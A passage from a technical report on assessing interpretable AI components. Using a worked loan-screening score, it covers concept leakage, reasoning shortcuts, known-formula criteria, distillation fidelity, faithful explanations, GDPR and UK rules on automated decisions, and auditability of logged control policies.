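In the last pair, both models predict every concept and the task label perfectly, but one model's task score drops 67 percentage points when a person supplies the correct concepts. Its label predictor had learned to use information other than the concepts, and that information is missing from the true concept values. The CTL and ICL scores identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

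These results come from synthetic data, where the researchers could control how much the concepts truly reveal. The scores are estimates that depend on the estimation method. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different measure, based on information theory. It was also tested mostly on synthetic data, and its stability varied with the classifier used to compute it. A leakage score is better for comparing two versions of a system than for certifying a single system.

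A score near zero can also have an innocent-looking but worrying cause. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four types of model, each trained once:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| CBM (the basic concept bottleneck model) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (represents each concept by vectors) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (represents concepts probabilistically) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
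| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM has by far the lowest leakage score, near zero, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts may have accurate names, but they don't explain the answer. An assessor who sees a very low leakage score should check that the decision uses the concepts at all.

The surest way to stop this kind of leakage is to use hard concepts with independent training. The encoder is then trained without the correct answers, and a concept value of 0 or 1 has no extra digits to carry other information. The usual objection is that this lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

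### Whether leakage is always a fault

That objection led Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) to defend leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without "scales" on its list needs another way to get the information that an animal is a reptile. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts omit and each concept's own information stays in a part of the model that an intervention can change separately.

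His main example is a model with 22 named bird concepts and 500 additional unnamed values. He trained it with a penalty for wrong answers given after someone enters the true concepts. It predicted concepts about as well as a leak-free model (93.65% against 93.90%, where guessing gives 50%), and its task accuracy was much higher (73.31% against 47.61%).

He also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point had 4.45 in common. Without the special penalty, the overlap with the leak-free model fell to 2.01.

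This is good evidence that a model can leak and still use its named concepts sensibly, but the names don't cover everything the model uses. In this model the extra information sits in 500 separate values, so an inventory can list 22 named components and one large unnamed one, and those 22 names may be accurate. A CEM mixes the concept and the extra information in a single vector, so the extra information can't be listed separately, and the label "striped wings" would cover whatever else the vector contains.

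Barbiero and colleagues take a different view in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They accept that extra information about the answer can be useful if the designer controls it well, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable. This seems right for judging names, because a person can allow for a separate component labelled "other", but will misread both concepts if "red" also depends on whether something is edible.

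Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't dispute that leakage may be dangerous when conditions change or when a model picks up misleading correlations, but he regards these as problems of neural networks in general. An assessor still has to consider them.

### Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrong meanings

With leakage, a value contains extra information besides the concept it is named for. In a reasoning shortcut, the system's hand-written rules and its answers are correct, but its learned concepts have the wrong meanings, so a value may not represent the named concept at all.

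Suppose a network reads two images, one of a 1 and one of a 2, and a rule adds its readings. The training data give only the correct sum, which is always 3. If the network reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, the sum is still 3, so training never corrects the mistake. A pair of 1s would expose it, because the correct sum is 2 and the system would return 4.

With more digits, the ambiguity can remain even under several constraints. Suppose images A, B, C and D show the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the network assigns each image a distinct digit from 1 to 4.

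| Information in the training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| A + D = 5 and B + C = 5 | 8 |
| The same, and A + B = 3 | 2 |
| The same, and a label stating that A is 1 | 1 |

Before the label is added, A, B, C and D can be read as either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 2, 1, 4, 3, and both readings make every sum correct. As *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains, many tasks don't contain enough information for a model to learn the correct concepts. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

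Nobody may notice that a network has confused two concepts until the concepts are put to a new use. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives the example of driving. An ordinary car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a network can confuse the two and the car will still stop when it should. An emergency vehicle may cross a red light but must stop for a pedestrian, so if engineers reuse the same concepts in one, the confusion could kill someone.

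One remedy is to add constraints, as in the table, but it's hard for developers to know when they have added enough. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies puzzles of this kind and constructs one in which shortcuts persist through longer cycles, such as reading 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1. It also proves that deciding whether a set of constraints rules out every shortcut is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so it is similarly difficult. An assessor can list every possible reading for four digits but not for a large system.

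Labelling a few concepts directly is often more practical. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests an architecture that learns concepts from one labelled example each. It measures concept accuracy with an F1 score, which reaches 100% only if a model has no missed cases and no false alarms. On a task about even and odd digits, a standard system scored 4% and the new architecture scored 96%. On a task with visual patterns, the scores were 25% and 94%.

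These are large gains for very little labelling, but the paper's theoretical argument assumes that examples of the same concept cluster in the network's internal representation. That is plausible for handwritten digits but much less certain for a concept like employment stability. Someone also has to know what a correct example looks like, so the concept still needs a definition.

Hard values don't prevent the swap, because the swapped readings are already plain 1s and 2s. Training the encoder independently on human concept labels helps, because it then learns the meanings from those labels rather than from the sums.

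### Four tests an assessor can run

Each of the four tests below misses a fault that another can catch.

| Test | Result if the name is correct | A fault that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the values with human labels | They agree about as well as two people do | Leakage: the "striped wings" values above agree perfectly |
| Change only the named thing | The value changes by the right amount | Other influences on the value |
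| Change everything else | The value stays the same | A component that always returns 0.5 |
| Overwrite the value with the true one | The final decision is at least as good | Leakage that the overwriting leaves intact |

People should label the test cases without seeing the component's values. The test set should also include cases where the named thing appears without the things that usually accompany it, and cases where those things appear without it. If every pedestrian in the test set appears beside a red light, agreement between the labels and the component's values doesn't show whether the network detects pedestrians or red lights.

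The test of changing everything else follows Barbiero and colleagues' definition of leakage, which is based on changes that should not affect a concept's value. In their example, if someone edits an image to turn an apple into a different red object, the value of the concept "red" should stay the same.

A model can pass an overwriting test even if its components are not what their names say. Parisini and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy after overwriting shows that a model leaks, but a model that passes may leak too. In CEMs, the leakier model may even do better on the test. Overwriting can also succeed on a component that predicts its concept poorly. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary neural network to respond correctly when 22 of its internal values were set to the true concepts, but did not train those values to match the concepts. Interventions worked well, although the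 values predicted the concepts with a score of only about 81%, compared with nearly 94% for his concept models.

### Testing "employment stability"

The loan screen's e has no definition yet, so nobody can begin to test it. An assessor might propose this one:

e = 0.5p + 0.5 × min(t, 24) / 24

Here p is 1 for a permanent contract and 0 for any other, and t is the number of months in the current job. This definition refers to facts outside the system, and two people working from the same employment records would calculate the same value. A lender may prefer a different definition, and would have to decide how to treat self-employed applicants, who have no contract.

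To compare the model's values with human labels, two people would calculate e from the employment records of perhaps 200 past applicants. They would use the records because the letter is only the applicant's account. An average gap of 0.1 between their values and the model's would shift the score S by two points, which is tolerable for most applicants but enough to change the outcome for someone who scores 59.

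The assessor edits one fact in a letter so that only the named thing changes. For an applicant with a permanent contract and six months in the job, the definition gives e = 0.5 + 0.5 × 6/24 = 0.625. Changing "six months" to "two years" should raise e to 1 and add 7.5 points to S. Changing "permanent" to "fixed-term" in the original letter should lower e to 0.125 and subtract 10 points from S. The assessor should submit each version several times, because a language model may return different values for the same text.

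The most revealing test here is probably to keep the contract and the months fixed and vary everything else, including the spelling, the formality, the length, the applicant's name and the prestige of the employer. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 0.4 and last missed a payment a year ago, so that h = 0.5. The first two terms of the score come to 50 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.5 = 45. If a plainly written letter gets e = 0.6, the total is 57 and the case goes to a person. If a polished version of the same facts gets e = 0.8, the total is 61 and the screen approves the loan, so the applicant's prose would have decided the outcome through a component named employment stability.

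A separate test should vary only the salary mentioned in the letter. The screen's debt ratio already includes income, so if e rises with the salary, the score counts income twice. The assessor can also look for this leakage between concepts in past cases by checking whether e still correlates with income among applicants with the same contract type and time in the job.

The formula shows that changing e by 0.1 always moves S by two points, so no experiment is needed to measure that effect. It is more useful to replace e in past cases with the values from the records and check whether S still separates the loans that people repaid from those they didn't. If it does so less well, the model's e was contributing something other than employment stability. This comparison leaves out everyone whom the screen turned away, because the lender knows the outcome only for loans it made.

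The loan screen has one advantage over a jointly trained concept model. If nobody has trained the language model on loan outcomes, training has not added information about repayment to e. The prompt could still add it, for instance by mentioning that the letter supports a loan application, so the assessor should compare the results with and without that mention.

As the screen stands, e gets "not met" for its name. The lender could adopt a definition and run the tests. It could also ask the language model only for the contract type and the number of months, then calculate e from them with a hand-written formula. Anyone could check both facts against the letter. The easiest fix is to rename e "language model's rating of the letter", which would be accurate, but the lender would then have to explain why such a rating should be worth up to 20 points.

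## Known formulas: testing whether a person can compute and reason with them

If the employment stability component were named correctly, applicants would know what the lender measures, but they would need a formula to know how much it counts. Developers use "known formula" loosely, and a component can meet some of the criteria below while failing others.

| Criterion | Test | How the loan screen could fail |
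|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Someone outside the development team asks for the formula and receives it | The lender lists the factors but not the weights 50, 30 and 20 |
| Complete | The text fixes the output for every input, including units, rounding and missing values | The text leaves open whether 59.6 rounds up to 60 |
| Executable by someone else | A second person programs the formula from the text alone and gets the same outputs on past cases | The text covers S, but only the lender can run the language model that returns e |
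| Small enough to reason with | A person can work out by hand how a change in an input moves the output | The lender replaces the sum with a polynomial of a hundred terms |

Asking a second person to program the formula is the best check that its description is complete, because anyone writing working code will find the gaps. It also exposes outdated descriptions.

A formula counts as known only if a person can compute with it, which is realistic only when the component is small enough. A component that fails only because of its size should be rated "partly met", with the reason given beside the rating. This criterion applies to each component separately and does not limit the size of the whole system.

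### A network with 4,610 known parameters

A small neural network shows why disclosing a formula is not enough. Suppose the network has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. It takes four numbers as input, the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, and scores two actions, push left and push right. Two hidden layers of 64 units each connect the inputs to the scores. Each hidden unit multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and returns the total, or 0 if the total is negative.

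| Layer | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 4 × 64 = 256 | 64 | 320 |
| Second hidden layer | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| Output | 64 × 2 = 128 | 2 | 130 |
| Whole network | 4,480 | 130 | 4,610 |

If the developer publishes the structure and all 4,610 numbers, the formula is fully disclosed and anyone with a laptop can run it. A single decision takes 4,480 multiplications, so a person with a pocket calculator would need more than twelve hours at ten seconds per multiplication.

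Reasoning about the network is harder than doing its arithmetic. The network behaves like a simple linear formula as long as the same hidden units stay above 0, so a computer can work out how much each input counts in one particular case. But those weights may change when an input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off. The first hidden layer alone can divide the possible inputs into as many as 679,121 regions, the maximum for 64 flat cuts through a four-dimensional space, and the second layer can divide them further. Even someone who knew every parameter would have no practical way to say in general what the controller does as the pole leans further to the right.

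### Three questions to ask of a formula

PyKale's *System transparency*, a page of teaching material on machine learning, suggests a practical test of whether someone can reason with a formula. It draws on work by Ostmann and Dorobantu from 2021 and comes down to three questions:

1. Which inputs does the system use?
2. How do they change the output?
3. Which inputs would produce a given output?

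PyKale gives the example of a credit score y = 200 + 0.5x, where x is weekly income in pounds. Income is the only input, each extra pound adds half a point, and a score of 600 requires an income of £800. People can usually still list the inputs of a complex learned model, but they may be unable to work out from its formula how a change in an input affects the output, or what input would produce a given output.

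The loan screen takes slightly more work. Suppose an applicant has a monthly income of 3,000 and monthly debt payments of 1,200, last missed a payment 12 months ago, and submitted a letter that gets e = 0.7.

r = min(1,200 / 3,000, 1) = 0.4

h = min(12, 24) / 24 = 0.5

S = 50(1 − 0.4) + 30 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.7 = 30 + 15 + 14 = 59

The applicant is one point short of approval, so the screen refers the case to a person.

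The inputs are income, debt payments, months since the last missed payment, and the letter. The letter makes the list open-ended because it can mention anything. The table gives the answers to the other two questions for this applicant, with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Effect on S | Value that would reach 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | Each reduction of 60 adds 1 point | 1,140 |
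| Income | A rise adds points, but fewer as income grows | About 3,158 |
| Months since last missed payment | Each month adds 1.25 points, up to 24 months | 13 |
| e | Each 0.1 adds 2 points | 0.75 |

These effects don't hold for everyone, because of the caps. For someone with an income of 3,000 and debt payments of 4,000, r is capped at 1, so cutting the payments to 3,500 would leave S unchanged.

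The formula also stops being useful at the handover point. It shows that the applicant needs e = 0.75, but nobody can calculate which letter would get that value or whether a permanent contract would be enough.

A formula is incomplete without its units. For example, if a clerk entered this applicant's monthly debt payments and annual income, r would be 1,200 / 36,000 = 0.033, S would be 77, and the screen would approve the loan.

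### Readable forms and how to compute them

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts eleven techniques as broadly interpretable in *Task 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. For some of them, such as regressions and decision trees, it says this depends on the number of inputs. Four forms are especially useful for systems that people should be able to work through by hand. The examples here are invented.

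| Form | Example | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Points-based score | Debt ratio under 0.3: +3. Missed payment in the past year: −2. Two years in the job: +1. Approve at 3 or more. | Add the points that apply and compare the total with the cut-off |
| Additive model | Score = f(debt ratio) + g(history) | Read each input's contribution from its own curve or table, then add |
| Short rule list | If the applicant missed a payment in the past three months, decline. Otherwise, if the debt ratio is under 0.3, approve. Otherwise, refer. | Start at the top and stop at the first rule that applies |
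| Symbolic expression | min(debt payments / income, 1) | Work outwards from the innermost operation |

People can write points-based scores themselves or fit them to data. The ICO's list includes one fitted version, the supersparse linear integer model, which uses few inputs and whole-number weights so that a person can do the sum without a calculator.

In an additive model, each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so a person can study one input's curve at a time. The loan score is additive in r, h and e. It isn't additive in income and debt payments, because the same rise in income helps an applicant with larger debt payments more. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) write in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that the most common models for financial risk scoring are additive models with few inputs and stepped curves. Such a model is easy to print as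 a table with one row per step.

Developers can also combine the forms. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used a search procedure to find short programs that schedule jobs in a factory. One program chooses among three standard scheduling rules, using five measures of the factory's state: the balance of load across machines (L), the share of machines available (M), the share of operations available (O), the balance of remaining job times (J) and the balance of the shortest remaining operation times (T).

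1. If 1.00 + 0.79L − 0.84M + 1.20O − 0.84J − 1.84T > 0, put the job with the most work remaining first.
2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24L + 1.66M + 1.35O − 1.98J + 1.46T > 0, put the job with the fewest operations remaining first.
3. Otherwise, put the shortest operation first.

Suppose all five measures are 0.5. The first sum is 0.235, so the job with the most work remaining goes first. If T rises to 0.8 and the other measures stay at 0.5, the first sum falls to −0.317 and the second is 0.453, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. The switch happens when T reaches about 0.63. Anyone can check this with ten multiplications. It's harder to explain why the weight on T should be −1.84, because it came from an optimisation procedure rather than a person's reasoning.

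### Readable formulas that are hard to follow

A component can have one of these forms and still be too complicated to reason with. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, reproduce a policy from an earlier system, INSIGHT, that plays the video game Pong with polynomials. The policy computes a score for each move from numbered positions of the ball and the two paddles. One of the shorter polynomials, for a move up, is

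up = 0.23a₁² + 0.59a₁a₂ + 0.4a₂² + 0.11a₂ − 1.5a₄² − 3.6a₄ + 0.068b₃ + 1.1

where the a's are vertical positions of the policy's own paddle and b₃ is a position of the opponent's.

A person could compute this in a few minutes, but would struggle to say what it means. A small increase in a₁ changes the score at a rate of 0.46a₁ + 0.59a₂, so its effect also depends on another position. The ball, which a human player would watch first, isn't in the expression, but affects the choice through the polynomials for other moves. To explain why the paddle went up, a reader would have to compare this score with all the others, some of which are far longer.

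Emunds and colleagues also print a decision tree for Pong from a system called SCoBots. At least four of its comparisons lead to the same action whether they are true or false. One tests how far the ball has moved horizontally and then returns "right" in either case. A reader would naturally assume that the ball's movement affected the choice of action.

Their own solution is to use rules only for high-level choices. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, their rules choose a skill such as surfacing or fighting, and a neural network carries it out.

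| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average conditions checked per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose each movement | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| Emunds and colleagues, rules that choose a skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The comparison is less favourable than it looks because the new rules do less. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out the neural skills, and they have not yet tested whether people understand the agents better. In a component table, the rule list would be short enough to pass, but each skill would need its own row, marked as learned and opaque.

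Ordinary code can be easy to read and still mislead. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write controllers for a simulated steel mill, which flattens a heated slab over a series of passes. The best controller chose the reduction for each pass in three steps:

1. If the mill can remove all the remaining excess thickness in this pass, remove it.
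2. Otherwise, if the excess is less than the mill can remove in one pass, remove half of it.
3. Otherwise, choose a reduction based on the size of the grains in the steel.

Step 2 can never run, because step 1 already handles every case it covers. A comment in the code describes step 2 as a conservative split into two passes. An engineer who read the comment could easily believe that the mill finishes a slab in two gentle passes, when it actually takes one.

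The same controller got stuck on 5 of 42 jobs outside the range of conditions used to develop it. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the slab was still 3.400015 mm too thick, and the mill could remove at most 3.4 mm, so Step 1 didn't apply. Step 3 calculated a reduction of 5.4 × (1 − exp(−0.1)), or about 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change and the controller repeated this output on every remaining pass. Nobody could have predicted this from the controller's code alone, because the 1 mm rule is part of the simulator. A complete description of a formula has to include any rule that changes its output before the output takes effect.

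One advantage of executable formulas is that computers can check them. Siboni and colleagues checked 174 controllers, in a median of 0.05 seconds each, and proved that none would ever make a slab thinner than its target. They also tested whether each controller responded to its inputs. On the test inputs, 53% never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature, although both were available. None of the checks covered whether the slab kept getting thinner, so the audit did not detect the stall. The checking software also had bugs. An early version produced invalid proofs of a property for 63 controllers because it treated the reduction as a constant.

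### Formulas distilled from a network

Developers sometimes train a neural network first and then look for a formula that imitates it. They record the network's inputs and outputs and search for a short expression or set of rules that gives similar outputs. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the agreement between the copy and the original fidelity:

fidelity = cases in which the copy and the network give the same output / all cases compared

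For outputs that are continuous numbers, they measure the average distance between the two instead.

Suppose a formula agrees with a network on 970 of 1,000 past loan applications, a fidelity of 97%. The 30 disagreements may well be concentrated near the cut-off, among the applicants with most reason to question the result. If the lender uses the formula to explain the network's decisions, those 30 people will get reasons for a decision the network didn't make. Even for the other 970, the network may have reached the same answer in a different way. The known formula therefore describes only an approximation of the network, whose own formula is still a very long list of weights. The ICO tells organisations that tools for explaining an opaque model won't give a full picture of it, and that they should make this clear to staff and the people affected.

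Developers avoid this problem if they let the copy replace the network. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so for two tasks in a mobile phone system: dividing radio capacity between services, and moving phones from one cell to another. Their framework, DeRAN, searches for a readable policy that minimises

(1/N) × Σ d(network's output, copy's output)

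where the sum runs over N recorded steps and d measures the distance between the two outputs. It produces algebraic expressions for radio capacity and if-then rules for moving phones. On a live test system, the readable policies earned 78% of the neural network's total reward on the first task and 87% on the second.

These percentages measure reward, not fidelity to the network's actions. Two controllers can earn similar rewards by taking different actions, and a copy that matched 99% of the network's actions could lose a lot of reward through the remaining 1%. When a formula replaces the network, reward is the more useful measure, because the formula no longer has to explain what the network does.

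An examiner would still need several rows for DeRAN. Before the formula runs, a learned encoder turns raw measurements into concepts, such as the load on a cell, each with a value from 0 to 1. Experts decide which measurements each concept may use, but training determines how the encoder combines them. After the formula runs, a safety component corrects actions that break fixed constraints and may substitute an earlier, verified action if a risk estimator detects danger. DeRAN also keeps refitting the formula to new records from the neural network, so a printed copy can go out of date.

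### Faithful explanations from a private model

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose a readable model, because a competitor could quickly copy a short formula. Zhong and colleagues argue that a company should be able to keep the whole model private and still give each rejected applicant a faithful explanation. They warn that otherwise companies may keep using opaque models with explanations that don't reflect how the models work.

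Their method applies to models that reject an applicant if any one of several rules matches. Suppose one rule rejects everyone with an income below 5,000. If the company quoted that rule, it would reveal the outcome for every low earner. The method instead adds conditions that also happen to be true of this applicant, and gives the reason as "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". By the paper's definition, an explanation E is faithful if it contains every condition of a rule R that the applicant satisfies:

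R ⊆ E

The software chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible, within a limit on length.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets against a simulated attacker who could submit 2,000 applications and then train a copy of the model. On two of the datasets, the attacker's copy was usually less accurate than when the company quoted its real rules, and sometimes the attacker did about as badly as with no explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset, and they concede that an attacker with enough queries can copy any model.

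The paper also compares its explanations with those from LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model around a single case. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 20% of applicants whom the model would not reject fitted a LIME explanation for someone else's rejection. For the new method the figure was zero, which the definition guarantees because anyone who satisfies E also satisfies R.

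"Faithful" here guarantees only that everyone who fits the explanation is rejected. Some of the stated conditions may have played no part in the decision. In the example, the model does not use age, but a 20-year-old applicant would reasonably conclude from the explanation that it does and that reapplying at 21 might help.

Zhong and colleagues defend the definition by pointing out that the company could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older. The model would make the same decisions, and the explanation would then contain a real rule. They are right, but that rule would mislead the applicant just as much. Zhong and colleagues would also tell applicants that there may be other reasons for the rejection, but this doesn't help someone who was given a condition that made no difference to the decision.

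Publishing the formula would let applicants recalculate their own scores and look for the easiest way to improve them. Outsiders could also test how the formula treats different groups, which is very difficult to do from individual explanations. However, the company would lose its secret, and some applicants might learn to manipulate their inputs. A reasonable compromise is for the company to give the complete formula to an independent examiner, who programs it and compares the results with past decisions. Applicants would then receive individual explanations that mention only conditions the model used. These explanations would be worth having, even though they would still reveal some of the model.

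### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court handling the dispute, the information she received, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good.

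The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose at least the following:

- the personal data that it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check the information. Her request is close to a demand for a complete formula that someone else can execute.

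In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data to reach an automated decision. The company can't satisfy this right merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

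The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions the more useful approach of telling people how far different data would have led to a different result. This is the third question that a person should be able to answer with a formula. For the applicant with S = 59, the lender could write: "Approval starts at 60 points and you scored 59. Monthly debt payments of 1,140 instead of 1,200 would have been enough." The lender couldn't write anything as definite about the letter.

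The formula still matters under this ruling, because a description of the procedure "actually applied" is hard to verify without it. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the case, suggests that the explanation arguably must cover how raw data become the model's inputs and how the model turns those inputs into scores. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

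Rulings the EU court has made since the end of 2020 don't bind UK courts, and UK law has also changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition on fully automated decisions that have significant effects (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Since 5 February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make such decisions if they provide safeguards. These include a duty to give people information about significant decisions made about them, according to the government summary *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*.

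The ICO issued draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and planned to keep the previous version available until it finalised the new one. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year.

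*Task 3*, the ICO's advice on choosing a model, now opens with a notice about the Act. The advice recommends that organisations prioritise interpretable models and avoid opaque ones when they process data about people's social characteristics or behaviour. By that standard, a lender would struggle to justify using a language model to score applicants' letters when a two-term formula could calculate employment stability from their records.

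## Observable intermediates: recording, checking and replacing each step

Even if a lender publishes its scoring formula, applicants can't check their scores without the values that went into it. The applicant in the worked example scored 59 with r = 0.4, h = 0.5 and e = 0.7. Someone with r = 0.32, h = 0.5 and e = 0.5 would also score 59. If the lender's log holds only "59, refer", nobody can tell from it which values produced the score.

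Storing the values is the least that a lender can do. The criteria below run from weakest to strongest.

| Criterion | Test | How the loan screen could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Pick a past case and read every value between input and action | The lender stored S but not r, h and e |
| Replayable | Run the case again from the record and compare the values and the decision | The language model returns e = 0.7 one day and 0.75 the next, which turns a referral into an approval |
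| Causal | Change only this value and see whether later steps change | The model prints a reason for e, but the reason has no effect on e |
| Replaceable | Enter a different value and check that the system continues from it | A loan officer corrects e to 0.8, but the program goes on using 0.7 |

Because the language model may give different outputs for the same case, the lender can store e and replay the case from there. An examiner can then reproduce the score and the action, but still has to take the value of e on trust.

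A replay can reproduce a value that didn't cause the result. Suppose the language model returns a rating and then a sentence justifying it. With all randomness turned off, a replay would reproduce both exactly, but the sentence can't have caused the rating because the model wrote it afterwards.

A value can also influence later steps without determining them. If the officer raises e from 0.7 to 0.8, the formula gives S = 61, which means approval. If S rose only to 59.5, e would still matter, but the officer couldn't rely on a correction having the effect the formula specifies.

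### Matching a person's steps within a tolerance

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, tried to define understanding by comparing intermediate results. They take two systems, A and B, where A might be a person and B a model. A understands B on a given input if A has a sequence of results that stays close to B's at every step:

dist(aᵢ, bᵢ) < δ for every step i

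Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the results at step i, dist is a distance suited to the type of value, and δ is a small tolerance. The degree to which A understands B is the share of inputs on which the condition holds. A may include steps that B lacks, so A can understand B without B understanding A.

Suppose a clerk works through the loan case by hand and rates the letter at 0.68. Her results are 0.4, 0.5, 0.68 and 58.6, while the screen's are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 59. The two sets match at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.1. A tolerance of 0.5 is strict for a score out of 100 but almost worthless for e, which runs from 0 to 1, so an examiner would have to rescale the distances before applying δ.

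The definition requires more than correct predictions, but it covers only whether values match, not whether they cause the decision. A screen could display r, h, e and S correctly and then decide by postcode. If its decisions happened to match the clerk's on the cases she tried, she would meet the definition of understanding it on those cases. The definition also doesn't require that anyone be able to replace a value.

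Pan and Zhang point out a difficulty with using a person as system A. Someone might recognise a handwritten 4 from two crossing strokes, from a different pair of shapes, or at a glance with no steps at all. Pan and Zhang conclude that nobody can list all the ways people recognise things. In practice, they therefore show a user what each artificial neuron responds to and ask whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. This replaces matching steps with judging names, and one user's approval is weaker evidence than the tests for names described earlier.

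### Eight networks with exact records

Even a perfect record can leave a decision unexplained. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained small neural networks on two standard control tasks and kept unusually complete logs. The tasks were CartPole, the pole-balancing task described earlier, and Acrobot, in which the network has to swing up a two-part arm. Liu trained eight networks on each task from different random starting points, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, like the 4,610-parameter example.

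Comparing the networks required a shared coding of states. Liu divided each measurement into four ranges, using cut points taken from runs of random actions and fixed before training began. CartPole has four measurements, which gives 4^4 = 256 possible state codes, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4^6 = 4,096. If each network had used its own cut points, the same code could have referred to different ranges of measurements in different networks.

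Software then turned each training log into rules of the form "in state code c, take action a". A rule needed at least eight supporting observations, and the network had to have chosen a in at least 70% of its visits to c.

Liu split auditability into six properties, which the paper calls predicates, and tested each one separately.

| Property | Test | Result | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
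| Trace integrity | Check the log for alterations and replay it | Passed on both tasks | Why the network acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Rebuild the log from a compressed copy | Passed on both tasks | Any explanation of the network |
| Rule coverage | Count the steps in new runs that match a rule | 98.3% on CartPole and 95.7% on Acrobot, for the combined rules | Whether the rules are correct |
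| Behavioural agreement | Compare two networks' actions on fresh states | 51.4% on CartPole, not measured on Acrobot | Whether the networks share a strategy |
| Composition quality | Score a policy that combines all eight sets of rules | Mixed | Whether this is the best way to combine them |
| Value-model reliability | Test a model that predicts future reward | Failed on both tasks | Whether it can combine policies well |

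The software gave each log entry a code computed from the entry and the previous code, so altering any entry would break the chain of codes. Liu changed one reward in the first record of a copy, and the check rejected it at step 1. The replay fed the recorded actions back into the simulator and compared the results with the log. Every step matched exactly, across more than 1.1 million steps on CartPole and 1.7 million on Acrobot. The replay didn't rerun the networks' choices, so it verified the consequences of each choice but not how the network made it.

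The most striking result concerns the rules. Liu measured the overlap between two networks' rules as

overlap = rules in both sets / rules in either set

The average overlap across all 28 pairs of CartPole networks was 0.56. One pair with an overlap of 0.58 shared 77 state codes and recommended the same action for every one. But on 10,000 fresh states, those two networks chose the same action 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each network's more common action on the states from its own runs would have scored 51.3%. On 5,000 states from one network's runs, that network chose left and right almost equally often, while the other chose the same direction 4,994 times.

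Liu suggests that the coding may be too coarse. Two networks can share a rule for a state code and still output different actions in many of the exact states it covers. Another possible reason is that the rules summarise actions taken throughout training, whereas the comparison used the finished networks.

On Acrobot, where the worst possible score is −500, the results depended on how Liu collected the rules. When several rules matched, the combined policy normally followed the one with the highest confidence. With rules built from the actions that the networks had sampled in training, this policy scored −443, while choosing at random among the matching rules scored −187. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the action that each network rated highest, the combined policy scored −142 and random choice scored −234.

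High coverage can be misleading too. In a separate experiment, Liu forced the CartPole networks to follow their own rules during training. Average coverage in new runs rose from 48% to 76%, but agreement between the rules and the networks' own choices fell from 89% to 68%. The software kept revising the rules from logs full of actions the rules had forced, so it never withdrew a rule.

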